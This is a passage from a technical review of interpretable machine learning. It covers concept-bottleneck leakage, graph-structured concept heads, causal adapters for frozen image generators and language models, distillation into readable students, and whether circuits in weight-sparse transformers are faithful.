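On the animals, the residual model beats a linear predictor given the true concepts by more than 15 points, so the unnamed variables must supply information that the nine concepts lack. On the birds, the 22 true concepts would be enough for 84.9% accuracy, but the strict bottleneck reaches only 47.9% because it predicts the concepts imperfectly. Much of the gain from the residual variables on the birds therefore comes from compensating for these prediction errors. This weakens the argument that bird classifiers need leakage because their concept list is too short,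 since better concept prediction could recover much of the loss without leakage.

The number of residual variables also matters. With 20, corrections improved accuracy on the birds even without an intervention loss, but with 500 they changed almost nothing, because the predictor had learned to get its answer from the residual variables. Adding the intervention loss made the large version respond to corrections about as well as the small one.

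Kalampalikis and colleagues control the side channel by switching it off at random during training, so that the predictor can't depend on it. They then measure how much each route contributes to the predictions, $\phi_c$ for the concepts and $\phi_y$ for the side channel, and report the concepts' share:

$$\mathrm{CCI} = \frac{\phi_c}{\phi_c + \phi_y}.$$

Switching the channel off more often raised this share, and models with a higher share gained more from corrections. On the clothing task, accuracy stayed close to that of a network without a bottleneck even when the channel was off nearly all the time in training. The researchers recommend a share above 0.5. This is a modest standard, since almost half of a model's predictive power can come from unnamed values. Reporting the share is still more transparent than using an ordinary bottleneck, where the same information can go undetected inside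 "tops".

### A graph over the concepts

An ordinary head treats concepts as a flat list, so if a user changes "clothes" to "shoes", the score for "tops" doesn't change. Several newer heads connect the concepts in a graph so that changing one can affect the others.

Kalampalikis and colleagues built one such head, CREAM, on a frozen backbone. A user draws the permitted links between concepts and from concepts to classes, and the network deletes every connection that the drawing doesn't allow. In the clothing graph, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". Concept $i$ has its own block $z_i$ of the backbone's features, and its score is

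$$\hat c_i = \sigma\big(g_i(z_i,\ z_{\text{parents of } i})\big).$$

Limiting each class to its own concepts also reduced leakage. Without a side channel, CREAM got 57% on the clothing task, just under the 60% achievable from the true concepts alone. Letting every concept influence every class, while keeping the links between concepts, raised accuracy to 68%. Accuracy reached 90% when the model also didn't encode that some concepts exclude each other. A score below 60% doesn't prove that nothing leaks, since a model could leak and make other mistakes, but these differences in accuracy are large.

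People supply CREAM's graphs. The clothing hierarchy is uncontroversial, and for CUB the researchers linked related attributes, such as the colours of different parts of the bird, in both directions. They compared CREAM with causal concept graph models, which can either accept a graph or discover one from the data. On the clothing task, these models reached 90.7% with a given graph and 68.8% with a discovered one, and the latter figure varied by about 15 points between training runs. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the two versions did equally well. A third design, C²BM, requires linear relations between concepts and a graph without loops. Both alternatives took between 2 and 20 times as long to train as an ordinary bottleneck, while CREAM took at most 2.5 times as long.

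To pass a correction along the graph, CREAM works backwards from the new score to the block $z_i$ that would have produced it, then recomputes everything that depends on that block. This requires the step from block to score to be reversible. Rounding scores to 0 or 1, the simplest protection against leakage, rules this out because a rounded score can't be traced back to a single value. The correction also leaves the side channel unchanged, so the side channel may still reflect the original prediction.

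Whether the change spreads correctly depends on what the user means by it. In the graph for faces, "high cheekbones" leads to "narrow eyes", and both lead to "smiling". This is sensible for reading a photograph, because raised cheeks are good evidence of a smile, but it is backwards as a causal graph. A smile raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, and pushing up someone's cheeks wouldn't make them smile. Kalampalikis and colleagues use causality only as an analogy and say they make no causal assumptions.

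When a user corrects a misread concept, the correction is evidence about an existing picture and should propagate in every direction, as the Gaussian model of Marcou and colleagues allows. Asking what would happen if the concept were different requires causal arrows, and the change should reach only the concept's effects. Researchers have mostly tested both kinds of head on corrections, taking them all from the labels of one photograph and scoring the accuracy of the final answer. Testing hypothetical changes requires a scene that someone can change, as Sood and Lee did when they removed a spring in both the simulator and the model and compared the results.

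## Causal adapters for frozen generators and language models

A causal adapter feeds the output of a graph over concepts into a frozen generator. The graph works out how changing one concept affects the others, and the generator shows what the changed scene would look like, which the graph can't do alone. *Causal-Adapter* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025, does this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model.

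### From attributes to an image

The designer supplies a causal graph and a set of labelled images. For the face photographs in CelebA, the graph covers four attributes: age, gender, beard and baldness. Age and gender affect the other two. Each attribute $y_i$ with causes in the graph gets its own equation,

$$y_i := f_i(\text{parents of } y_i) + u_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a small network and $u_i$ is Gaussian noise. The network learns from the labels alone and never sees an image. The values then reach the frozen generator by two routes.

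One route is the prompt, which reads "a human is @ and * and & and #", with one symbol per attribute. The vector for each symbol depends on the attribute's value:

$$v_i(y_i) = c_i + g_i(y_i),$$

where $c_i$ is a learned vector and $g_i$ is a learned linear map. A number can therefore move the vector gradually, which is hard to do with words. In brain scans, for example, the method can enlarge a fluid-filled ventricle by small steps.

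The other route is the adapter itself. It is a trainable copy of the first half of the generator's network, so it isn't especially small. At each step $t$ of removing noise, the adapter reads the noisy image $z_t$ and the attribute vectors $V$ and computes corrections $r_t$, called residuals, which the frozen network adds to its middle and later layers. Training uses the generator's usual task of predicting the noise $\epsilon$ in an image:

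$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(z_t, r_t, V, t) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}} .$$

The contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}}$ pulls together the vectors for the same attribute in different images and pushes apart the vectors for different attributes. Training takes less than a day on one GPU and updates only the adapter, $c_i$ and $g_i$.

### Making a face older

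A counterfactual describes what one particular case would have been like if something had been different. Suppose a photograph shows a 40-year-old, and hair greyness $h$ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on age $a$ by $h := 0.015(a - 30) + u_h$. This person's greyness is 0.25. To make the face older and let the hair follow, the method takes three steps:

1. **Infer the noise.** The equation predicts a greyness of 0.15 at age 40, so $u_h$ is 0.10, meaning this person greyed early. The photograph has noise of its own. As in contrastive diffusion alignment, the method finds this starting noise by running the frozen generator backwards, here with the photograph's true attributes. This noise should hold everything the attributes don't describe, such as the pose, the background and the shape of the face.
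2. **Set the attribute.** Age becomes 70. The equation for greyness still applies, with the same $u_h$, and gives $0.015 \times 40 + 0.10 = 0.70$.
3. **Regenerate.** The generator runs forwards from the same starting noise, but with the attribute vectors for age 70 and greyness 0.70.

Keeping $u_h$ makes the result specific to this person, whereas the average 70-year-old in the example has a greyness of only 0.60. Tong and colleagues' inference algorithm, as printed, draws a new $u_i$ at the second step, which would give the greyness of a random 70-year-old. Because the arrow runs from age to greyness, setting greyness to 0.70 directly, as hair dye would, leaves the age at 40.

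Hair colour isn't one of the four attributes in the actual face graph. The hair may still turn grey when a user raises the age, because the adapter learned its age vector from photographs in which older people tend to have greyer hair. But the user can't ask for an older face with the same hair colour, because the graph has no hair colour value to hold fixed.

### Testing an image of something that never happened

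There is usually no correct image to compare a counterfactual with, since no one can photograph the same person at 40 and at 70 on the same day. Researchers instead check properties that any correct counterfactual would have. Let $G(x, y \to y')$ be the image produced by changing the attributes of image $x$ from $y$ to $y'$, and let $d$ be a distance between images.

- Effectiveness is whether the requested change happened. A separately trained classifier reads the attribute from the new image.
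- Composition is whether changing nothing returns the original. The error is $d\big(x, G(x, y \to y)\big)$.
- Reversibility is whether undoing a change restores the original. The error is $d\big(x, G(G(x, y \to y'), y' \to y)\big)$.
- Realism is whether the new images resemble real ones as a group. The usual scores, FID and KID, compare the features that a pretrained network computes for the two groups, and lower is better.

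The distance $d$ is often LPIPS, which compares two images through a pretrained network's features and is 0 for identical images.

These tests have to be read together, because a model that returns its input unchanged passes all of them except effectiveness. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE) to change patients' ages in X-rays. Its reversibility error was 0.000, but the ages a classifier predicted from the edited images differed from the requested ages by 22.5 years on average, so the model had probably changed the images very little.

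Measured effectiveness also depends on the classifier. When Xing and colleagues ran six classifiers on the same edited X-rays, the share of edits counted as successful ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The competing methods ranked in nearly the same order under all six, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the percentages.

### Against generators trained for the task

The table shows the results Tong and colleagues report on CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels. The first four columns give effectiveness as an F1 score out of 100 for the attribute being changed. The other three methods train a generator on CelebA. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a second network.

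| Method | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | Composition (LPIPS) | Realism (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 35.0 | 90.9 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 0.282 | 59.4 |
| HVAE | 65.4 | 94.9 | 44.1 | 61.1 | 0.122 | 35.7 |
| GAN | 41.3 | 98.2 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 0.276 | 27.9 |
| Causal-Adapter | 58.5 | 99.9 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 0.017 | 8.2 |

Causal-Adapter was best on gender and beards, while HVAE was best on age and baldness. HVAE had an advantage here because one stage of its training used classifiers to improve effectiveness. The adapter's clearest gains were in composition and realism. Its FID was 71% lower than the GAN's by the figures in the table, although the paper's text gives 79%. On brain scans, it matched HVAE's error on brain volume and lowered FID from 74.7 to 9.1.

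None of these comparisons is matched. Stable Diffusion was already pretrained on a far larger image collection, so much of the gain in realism probably comes from the backbone. A somewhat closer comparison is with DiffCounter, another diffusion method, on higher-quality face photographs. The two methods changed smiles about equally well, with F1 scores of 94.2 for Causal-Adapter and 94.9 for DiffCounter. When the researchers reversed the change, Causal-Adapter's average error per pixel was 0.028 and DiffCounter's was 0.183. But the backbones still differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the adapter's contribution either.

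### Two adapters on one backbone

Xing and colleagues attached both Causal-Adapter and their own method, M-SPEC, to the same backbone, RadEdit, a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from text. M-SPEC replaces the text embeddings with learned vectors for four variables: view (the direction of the X-ray beam), effusion (fluid around the lungs), sex and age. It also trains a low-rank update, a compact correction to the backbone's weights, so the backbone isn't strictly frozen.

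The table gives results on 1,000 test images. Success is the share of images in which a classifier found the requested value, except for age, where the table gives the average error. KID is multiplied by 100.

| Variable changed | Success, Causal-Adapter | Success, M-SPEC | Reversibility, Causal-Adapter | Reversibility, M-SPEC | KID, Causal-Adapter | KID, M-SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | 56.3% | 60.0% | 0.278 | 0.202 | 4.64 | 2.69 |
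| Effusion | 53.1% | 68.2% | 0.223 | 0.174 | 1.85 | 1.40 |
| Sex | 16.0% | 54.7% | 0.186 | 0.150 | 1.64 | 0.75 |
| Age | 20.0 years off | 19.1 years off | 0.213 | 0.143 | 1.67 | 0.57 |

M-SPEC also had a lower composition error, about 0.06 against 0.09. The differences for view and age are small and could be due to chance, but those for effusion and sex are large, so how the variables enter a backbone matters a lot. Xing and colleagues suspect that M-SPEC does better because its vectors go directly into the input RadEdit already used for text, whereas Causal-Adapter needs a second network. The low-rank update may also help, and this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

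Some caution is warranted because one method's team reimplemented the other method. Causal-Adapter is sensitive to its settings. In the original tests on faces, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 3, which strengthens the attributes' influence, increased the F1 score for age from 42.0 to 58.8.

Two other methods in the study were not matched with these. SDXL, a general text-to-image generator, had the highest success rate on effusion, at 77.6%. It also changed other features, since a classifier found the original sex in only 68.0% of its images, compared with 97.6% for M-SPEC. RadEdit in its original form succeeded in 56.6% of cases and had a lower reversibility error than M-SPEC, but it needs someone to mark the region to edit.

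A frozen backbone can lose detail that no adapter working on its compressed images can restore. An example is RadCF, an X-ray generator that Xing and colleagues trained on images from one hospital and adapted to images from another institution. RadCF compresses each image with an autoencoder before generation. With the autoencoder frozen, the composition error on the new images was 0.092. Letting the autoencoder adapt reduced the error to 0.015, while retraining everything except the autoencoder left it at 0.106. When the new images came from the original hospital, freezing the autoencoder made almost no difference.

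The adapted version of RadCF successfully changed the view in about 99% of images and sex in about 87%, far above the rates for M-SPEC on RadEdit. The generators and their training data differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the choice of backbone matters at least as much as that of adapter.

### What the graph controls

The X-ray comparison changed one variable at a time and held the others at their original values, so it tested how well each method draws a requested change, not whether the causal graph works. Simulated scenes allow a better test of the graph. Tong and colleagues used pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow, where physics determines the shadow's length and position.

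They moved the light and measured the error in the shadow's length. The error was 0.235 without a graph, 0.104 with a graph containing a wrong arrow, and 0.051 with the correct graph. Supplying the true shadow values instead of calculating them gave 0.036, so the learned equations were nearly as good as the true ones. The wrong graph was hard to detect from the pendulum's angle and the shadow's position, where its errors were close to those of the correct graph and once slightly lower.

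Changing an effect directly was much harder. Setting the shadow's position shouldn't move the pendulum, because the causal graph has no arrow from the shadow to the pendulum. Yet Causal-Adapter's error in the pendulum's angle was 0.259, compared with 0.035 after moving the light. CausalDiffAE, a diffusion method trained on these scenes, had an error of 0.034 in the pendulum's angle when the shadow was changed. Causal-Adapter also missed the requested shadow length by 0.489, more than ten times its error when setting the light or the pendulum.

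The likely cause is that the shadow matches the light and the pendulum in every training image. The shadow's equation can be deleted from the graph, but the image network was trained only on images that satisfy it, so it tends to generate a scene like those.

Faces show a similar problem. Adding or removing a beard should leave gender unchanged, but afterwards the F1 score for gender was only 74.5 with Causal-Adapter, compared with 92.0 to 99.4 for the three retrained generators. A version without the contrastive loss and the prompt vectors scored 59.7 on a smaller validation set, so these had already helped. Some of the shortfall may come from the classifier, which was trained on photographs in which nearly all beards belong to men and may label a correctly drawn bearded woman as a man.

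The inferred noise can also preserve the old attributes, although it is supposed to contain only what the listed variables leave out. Xing and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the noise from a version of RadCF with a frozen autoencoder. The classifier recovered the original view with an AUC of 0.967 and sex with an AUC of 0.761, where chance is 0.5. When the model regenerates an image with a new view, its inputs therefore include both the new view and noise that still carries strong information about the old one.

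Most of these experiments assume the designer's graph is correct. Tong and colleagues also learned a graph from the pendulum data and recovered more of the true arrows than competing methods did, but that scene has only four variables. On real data, an unmeasured common cause can make the designer's graph wrong, and Xing and colleagues note that images and labels alone can't rule this out.

They also tested a graph in which effusion affects the view, because sicker patients are more often X-rayed lying down. When the graph implied a new view, the requested effusion appeared in 82.7% of cases, whether the view was allowed to change or held fixed. Reversibility and realism were worse when the view changed, as expected, since more of the image had to change. The experiment shows that the generator can follow the graph, but it doesn't show whether the graph is correct.

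Imperfect counterfactuals can still help check other models. Xing and colleagues trained effusion classifiers on data in which the view predicted the disease to varying degrees. They then used RadCF to change only the view in the test images. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% for the least biased classifier to 47% for the most biased. All the classifiers had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84 on the original images, and those scores wouldn't have revealed the problem.

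### A graph in a language model's attention cache

*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presents CausalBridge, a method that takes measurements from a system in which only some variables have names and gets a language model to name the rest. This is a narrower purpose than steering a model's general behaviour. One test case is a car that records twelve channels of data, six of them unlabelled.

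CausalBridge obtains a causal graph, either from documentation or from an algorithm that uses only the measurements. It then assigns every variable a vector in the space that a text encoder uses for phrases. Named variables keep the vectors of their names. The method adjusts the vectors of the other variables until each can be approximately computed from the vectors of that variable's causes, and variables that are independent in the graph have unrelated vectors.

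Suppose an unlabelled channel lies between vertical acceleration and pitch rate (how fast the car's nose tips up or down) in the graph and is independent of the steering wheel angle. In a toy version with three numbers per vector, let the names "vertical acceleration", "pitch rate" and "steering wheel angle" have the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. If the only goal is to keep each effect's vector close to its cause's, the best vector for the channel is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which is midway between the vectors for vertical acceleration and pitch rate and unrelated to the one for steering wheel angle. The real method learns how to transform a cause's vector, and it also favours vectors close to English phrases.

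The result enters the language model through its attention cache. As a language model reads, it stores a key and a value for every token at each layer, so that later tokens can attend to them. A trained adapter turns the channel's vector, along with those of some related variables, into a short prefix $P$, and learned matrices add keys and values for it at every layer $j$:

$$K_j = P\,W^K_j, \qquad V_j = P\,W^V_j .$$

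The model attends to these entries as it would to additional tokens, although they don't correspond to any words. The prompt also lists the channel's arrows, the named variables most correlated with it, and the phrases closest to its vector. The language model stays frozen apart from a low-rank update, which adds little on its own. For the unlabelled channel in the car, the model generated the correct name, "longitudinal acceleration", while a method without a graph generated "pitch rate".

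### Hidden names and larger models

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalBridge on five questionnaires, six simulated robot arms, three logs from real arms and ten drives of one car. They hid between 20% and 90% of the names and counted how often the model's answer matched the true name better than any other name in the same system. With half of the names hidden, CausalBridge did this 2.2 times as often as the best competing method on the car's channels. For the traits underlying questionnaire answers, the ratio rose from 1.5 with 20% of the names hidden to 1.9 with 75% hidden. On the robots and the car, CausalBridge's lead narrowed at 90% because too few named variables remained to anchor the others.

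Correlation also contributes to these results. On the robot arms, removing the list of correlated variables hurt performance more than removing the prefix when up to half of the names were hidden. The prefix mattered more only when at least 75% of them were hidden.

The researchers tested CausalBridge with language models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, reusing the same graph and vectors and retraining only the adapter. For each model, CausalBridge improved most over the model alone on robot and vehicle channels, less on the hidden traits, and only slightly on questionnaire items, whose wording already gives a language model good clues. With 90% of the names hidden, the three models performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that structure then matters more than model size, but it could also mean that all three were close to the lowest scores the task allows.

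They also suggest that the causal structure may be free of bias from human knowledge, because the algorithm finds the graph without using any names. The names are not free of this bias, since they depend on the known labels, the text encoder and the language model.

A correct name also doesn't show that the arrows are correct. In the car, the discovered graph has vertical acceleration causing longitudinal acceleration, which causes the pitch rate. But the researchers explain that vertical acceleration and pitch rate both arise when the car brakes or speeds up, which would make longitudinal acceleration their common cause. In the toy example, reversing the first arrow gives the same midpoint, and presumably the same name. CausalBridge could therefore name a channel correctly from a graph that would give the wrong answer about an intervention.

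## Distilling a large model into a structured student

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the answers of the large model, the teacher. This differs from a causal adapter, which keeps the large model and gives it extra inputs. If the student is a formula, a set of rules or a sparse network, people can read it and either study it or run it in place of the teacher.

### Learning from a teacher's answers

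An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, while a teacher gives a probability for every answer. Suppose a teacher's raw scores for three species of bird are 4, 2 and 0. A softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Distillation usually divides the scores by a temperature $\kappa$ first. With $\kappa = 2$, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the unlikely answers. If $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the teacher's and student's scores, the loss is

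$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_T/\kappa)\ \big\Vert\ \mathrm{softmax}(z_S/\kappa)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. This loss doesn't depend on how the student computes its output, so the student can have almost any structure.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) distills the second stage of a concept bottleneck model, the part that turns concept scores into a prediction. The student is a sum of shallow decision trees that treat each concept as present or absent. For example, one tree might raise the score for "gull" if a bird has webbed feet but not long legs.

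| Dataset | Teacher's predictor | Teacher | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, birds | Linear | 79.8% | 75.9% |
| TravelingBirds, birds on changed backgrounds | Linear | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| AGNews, news topics | Transformer | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| CEBaB, restaurant ratings ($R^2$) | Transformer | 0.868 | 0.871 |

The results on text are more useful, because there the trees replace a predictor that people can't read and lose almost nothing. On the birds, the teacher's predictor was already linear, and the trees lost 3.9 points. A much larger set of trees did no better, so the loss probably comes from reducing the concept scores to yes or no, which also removes information that leaks through them. But corrections worked better with the trees, which overtook the linear predictor after a person had checked three small groups of concepts on CUB, and after one group on TravelingBirds. In all four cases,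 people still can't read the network that scores the concepts.

### A radio network run by formulas

In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced a whole controller with a student called DeRAN. The teacher, a small network rather than a foundation model, had learned by trial and error to manage a 5G radio cell. They tested DeRAN on an indoor network with 14 phones. One task was to divide the cell's capacity among three kinds of traffic, including traffic that must arrive with little delay.

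Engineers first define four concepts and choose which of 12 measurements each may use. A small network then computes a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. Finally, a search program proposes formulas over the concepts and keeps the one that best reproduces the teacher's output, with a limit on how long the formula can get. For urgent traffic, it found

$$z = 1.74\,c_1 + 1.26\,c_1^2 + 0.62\,c_1 c_2 - 0.74\,c_3 ,$$

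where $c_1$ is the stress on urgent traffic, $c_2$ is the load on the cell and $c_3$ is the quality of the radio channel. If all three are 0.5, $z$ is 0.97. Raising the stress to 0.8 increases $z$ to 2.08, and an engineer can see from the squared term that each further increase in stress will matter more.

The student for the second task is a short list of rules for deciding when a phone should switch to a neighbouring cell. The first rule switches the phone if the neighbour's signal quality is more than 0.12 higher and its load is below 0.47. Two further rules cover a failing signal and poor service. If no rule applies, the phone stays on its current cell.

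The student earned 78% of the teacher's reward on the first task and 87% on the second. The table shows where the shortfall on the first task came from. Size is the number of symbols in the formulas, or an equivalent count for the neural network. The last column is the share of phones that missed their speed target.

| Version | Reward (teacher = 100) | Size | Missed target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
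| Teacher | 100 | – | 7.4 |
| Full student | 78.2 | 56 | 3.6 |
| Linear formulas | 74.3 | 34 | 11.2 |
| Neural network on the same concepts | 86.8 | 3,217 | 2.9 |
| Formulas on raw measurements | 58.3 | 78 | 15.2 |
| Full student without safety checks | 62.2 | 56 | 17.6 |

A neural network that used the same four concepts recovered 8.6 of the 21.8 lost points. The short formulas therefore account for about 40% of the loss, and most of the rest probably comes from reducing the measurements to four concepts. Formulas built directly on the raw measurements did much worse, so using concepts still helped.

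The student met its speed targets more often than the teacher only because of the safety checks. These correct any allocation that exceeds the cell's capacity and reuse an earlier safe decision when a separate small network predicts trouble. Someone who reads only the formulas therefore can't always predict what the system will do.

The training also doesn't ensure that the concepts match their names. Nobody labelled examples of "stress", and the network learned that value only because it helped to reproduce the teacher's output. Limiting the inputs controls which measurements can affect the value but doesn't guarantee that the value represents stress.

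### Training on swapped values

Training a student only to match its teacher's outputs does not constrain the student's internal steps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds such a constraint through interchange intervention training. The designer supplies a causal graph and assigns a group of the network's units to each variable in it. Training then copies one group's activations from one input to another, and the network must produce the output the graph gives when the corresponding variable's value is swapped in the same way.

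Suppose the graph calculates the spring force between the two balls in two steps. It first subtracts the rest length from the gap to get the stretch, then multiplies the stretch by the stiffness to get the force.

| Input | Gap | Rest length | Stiffness | Stretch | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Source | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Base with the source's stretch | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

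To make the same swap in the network, the method runs the source input, records the activations of the units assigned to the stretch, and inserts them while running the base input. The network should now output 8. An output of 4 would mean these units have no effect on the answer, and an output of 20 would suggest they also encode the stiffness. A network with either fault could still give the right force for every ordinary input, so only the swap reveals the fault.

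If $b$ is the base input, $s$ the source, $H$ the chosen units and $V$ the graph variable they stand for, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b,s}\Big[\ell\big(N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b),\ C_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big)\Big].$$

Here $N$ is the network's output after the swap, $C$ is the graph's output after the same swap, $\ell$ penalizes the difference, and $\lambda$ sets how much the swaps count. With squared error, an output of 4 gets a penalty of 16 and an output of 20 gets a penalty of 144.

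If the swap loss is zero, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it correctly predicts the result of every such swap. In practice, training only makes the loss small, and only on the input pairs it samples. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task with images of digits, a navigation task in language, and a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method gave better results than data augmentation or multi-task training on all three, and the networks matched their graphs more closely.

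*Causal Distillation for Language Models*, a 2021 paper, puts a teacher network in place of the graph. An alignment pairs groups of the student's neurons with groups of the teacher's. Both models undergo the same swap between two texts, and the student has to match the teacher's new output. The full loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = a_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + a_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + a_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cos}} + a_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{\text{DIITO}} .$$

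The first term trains the student to fill in missing words, the second to match the teacher's predictions, and the third to align its internal vectors with the teacher's. The fourth term is new and trains the student to match the teacher's predictions after a swap.

Training on swaps makes the student's computation more like the teacher's, but not easier to interpret. In the spring example, someone chose the stretch as a variable, so the units that carry it have a name. The teacher's groups of neurons have no names, so a student that copies them faithfully won't have named groups either. An interpretable student would need both named parts and training on swaps.

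Later work has mostly used the two ideas separately. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the original method to predict glucose in people with type 1 diabetes and warns that the results depend on which units the designer assigns to which variable. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version that teaches a network to ignore a variable. This version swaps in activations from an input that differs only in that variable and penalizes any change in the answer.

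Two other methods have similar names but leave the models' internal values alone. *Learning to Focus* (2025) deletes distracting words from the input and trains the student to match the teacher both with and without them. In *Causal Distillation* (2025), GPT-4 writes explanations of why evidence supports or contradicts a claim, and a smaller model learns to write similar ones. The smaller model's explanations may still not describe how it reaches its verdicts.

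### Transformers with few connections

A sparse network is readable even without a graph or a list of concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code at OpenAI. They set most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace.

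The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall prediction loss.

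The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

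Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. If the same nested list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model closes only one.

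Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They also caused the model to make a mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. This is good evidence of inspectability, because reading the parts led to a correct prediction about behaviour nobody had observed. But they interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

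A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, partly because graphics processors are built for dense blocks of numbers. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

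### Whether the sparse parts mean what they seem to

A small circuit that can do a task isn't necessarily the one the model uses. The search looks for any set of parts that can do the task while the rest are frozen at their average activations, a state the complete model is never in. Gao and colleagues also found that removing a circuit from the complete model made the model much worse at the task. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which the parts outside the circuit are given their activations from other inputs instead of their averages. Drori's 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's actual computations.

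Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied.

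Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, recovering 80% of the increase. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.009, recovering 10%. The rule meets both recovery thresholds, which are at least 75% where it applies and at most 25% elsewhere. To pass, it must also apply to no more than half of the text.

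| Model | Weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the clearest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable short description about sixfold, but at least 85% of the surviving weights in each sparse model still had none. These descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer.

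### Bridges to an existing model

The sparse models described so far learned directly from code or other text, without a teacher. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model beside it and connected the two with bridges. At each layer $i$, an encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's activations $h_i^{\text{d}}$ into the sparse model's format, and a decoder $g_i$ translates the sparse activations $h_i^{\text{s}}$ back.

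One loss term makes the translations accurate. Two more test mixtures of the models:

$$\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^{\text{d}} \,\big\Vert\, S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^{\text{d}} \,\big\Vert\, D_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}))\big).$$

Here $y^{\text{d}}$ is the dense model's prediction, and $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ are the sparse and dense models from layer $i$ onwards. In the first sum, the dense model runs the layers before $i$ and the sparse model runs the rest. In the second, the roles are reversed. In both cases, the result should match $y^{\text{d}}$. This training compares the two models at every layer, whereas ordinary distillation compares only their final predictions.

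The bridges also translate edits to the student into edits to the teacher. Suppose a channel in the sparse model is 2 for a double quotation mark and $-2$ for a single one. Changing the mark from double to single means adding $-4$ to the channel. If the bridge translates one unit of this channel into $(0.5, -0.25, 0)$ in a dense model with three activations, the edit adds $(-2, 1, 0)$ to those activations.

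Gao and colleagues tried two such edits on a dense model with four layers. The first, which targeted the type of quotation mark, made the model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The second changed a channel that shows whether a line of code should end in a colon, and had a weaker effect. These edits are direct evidence about the dense model because its output changed as the sparse model's circuit suggested. The researchers call the results preliminary, and two edits to one small model can't show that the rest of the student matches the dense model.

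### How narrow a student can be

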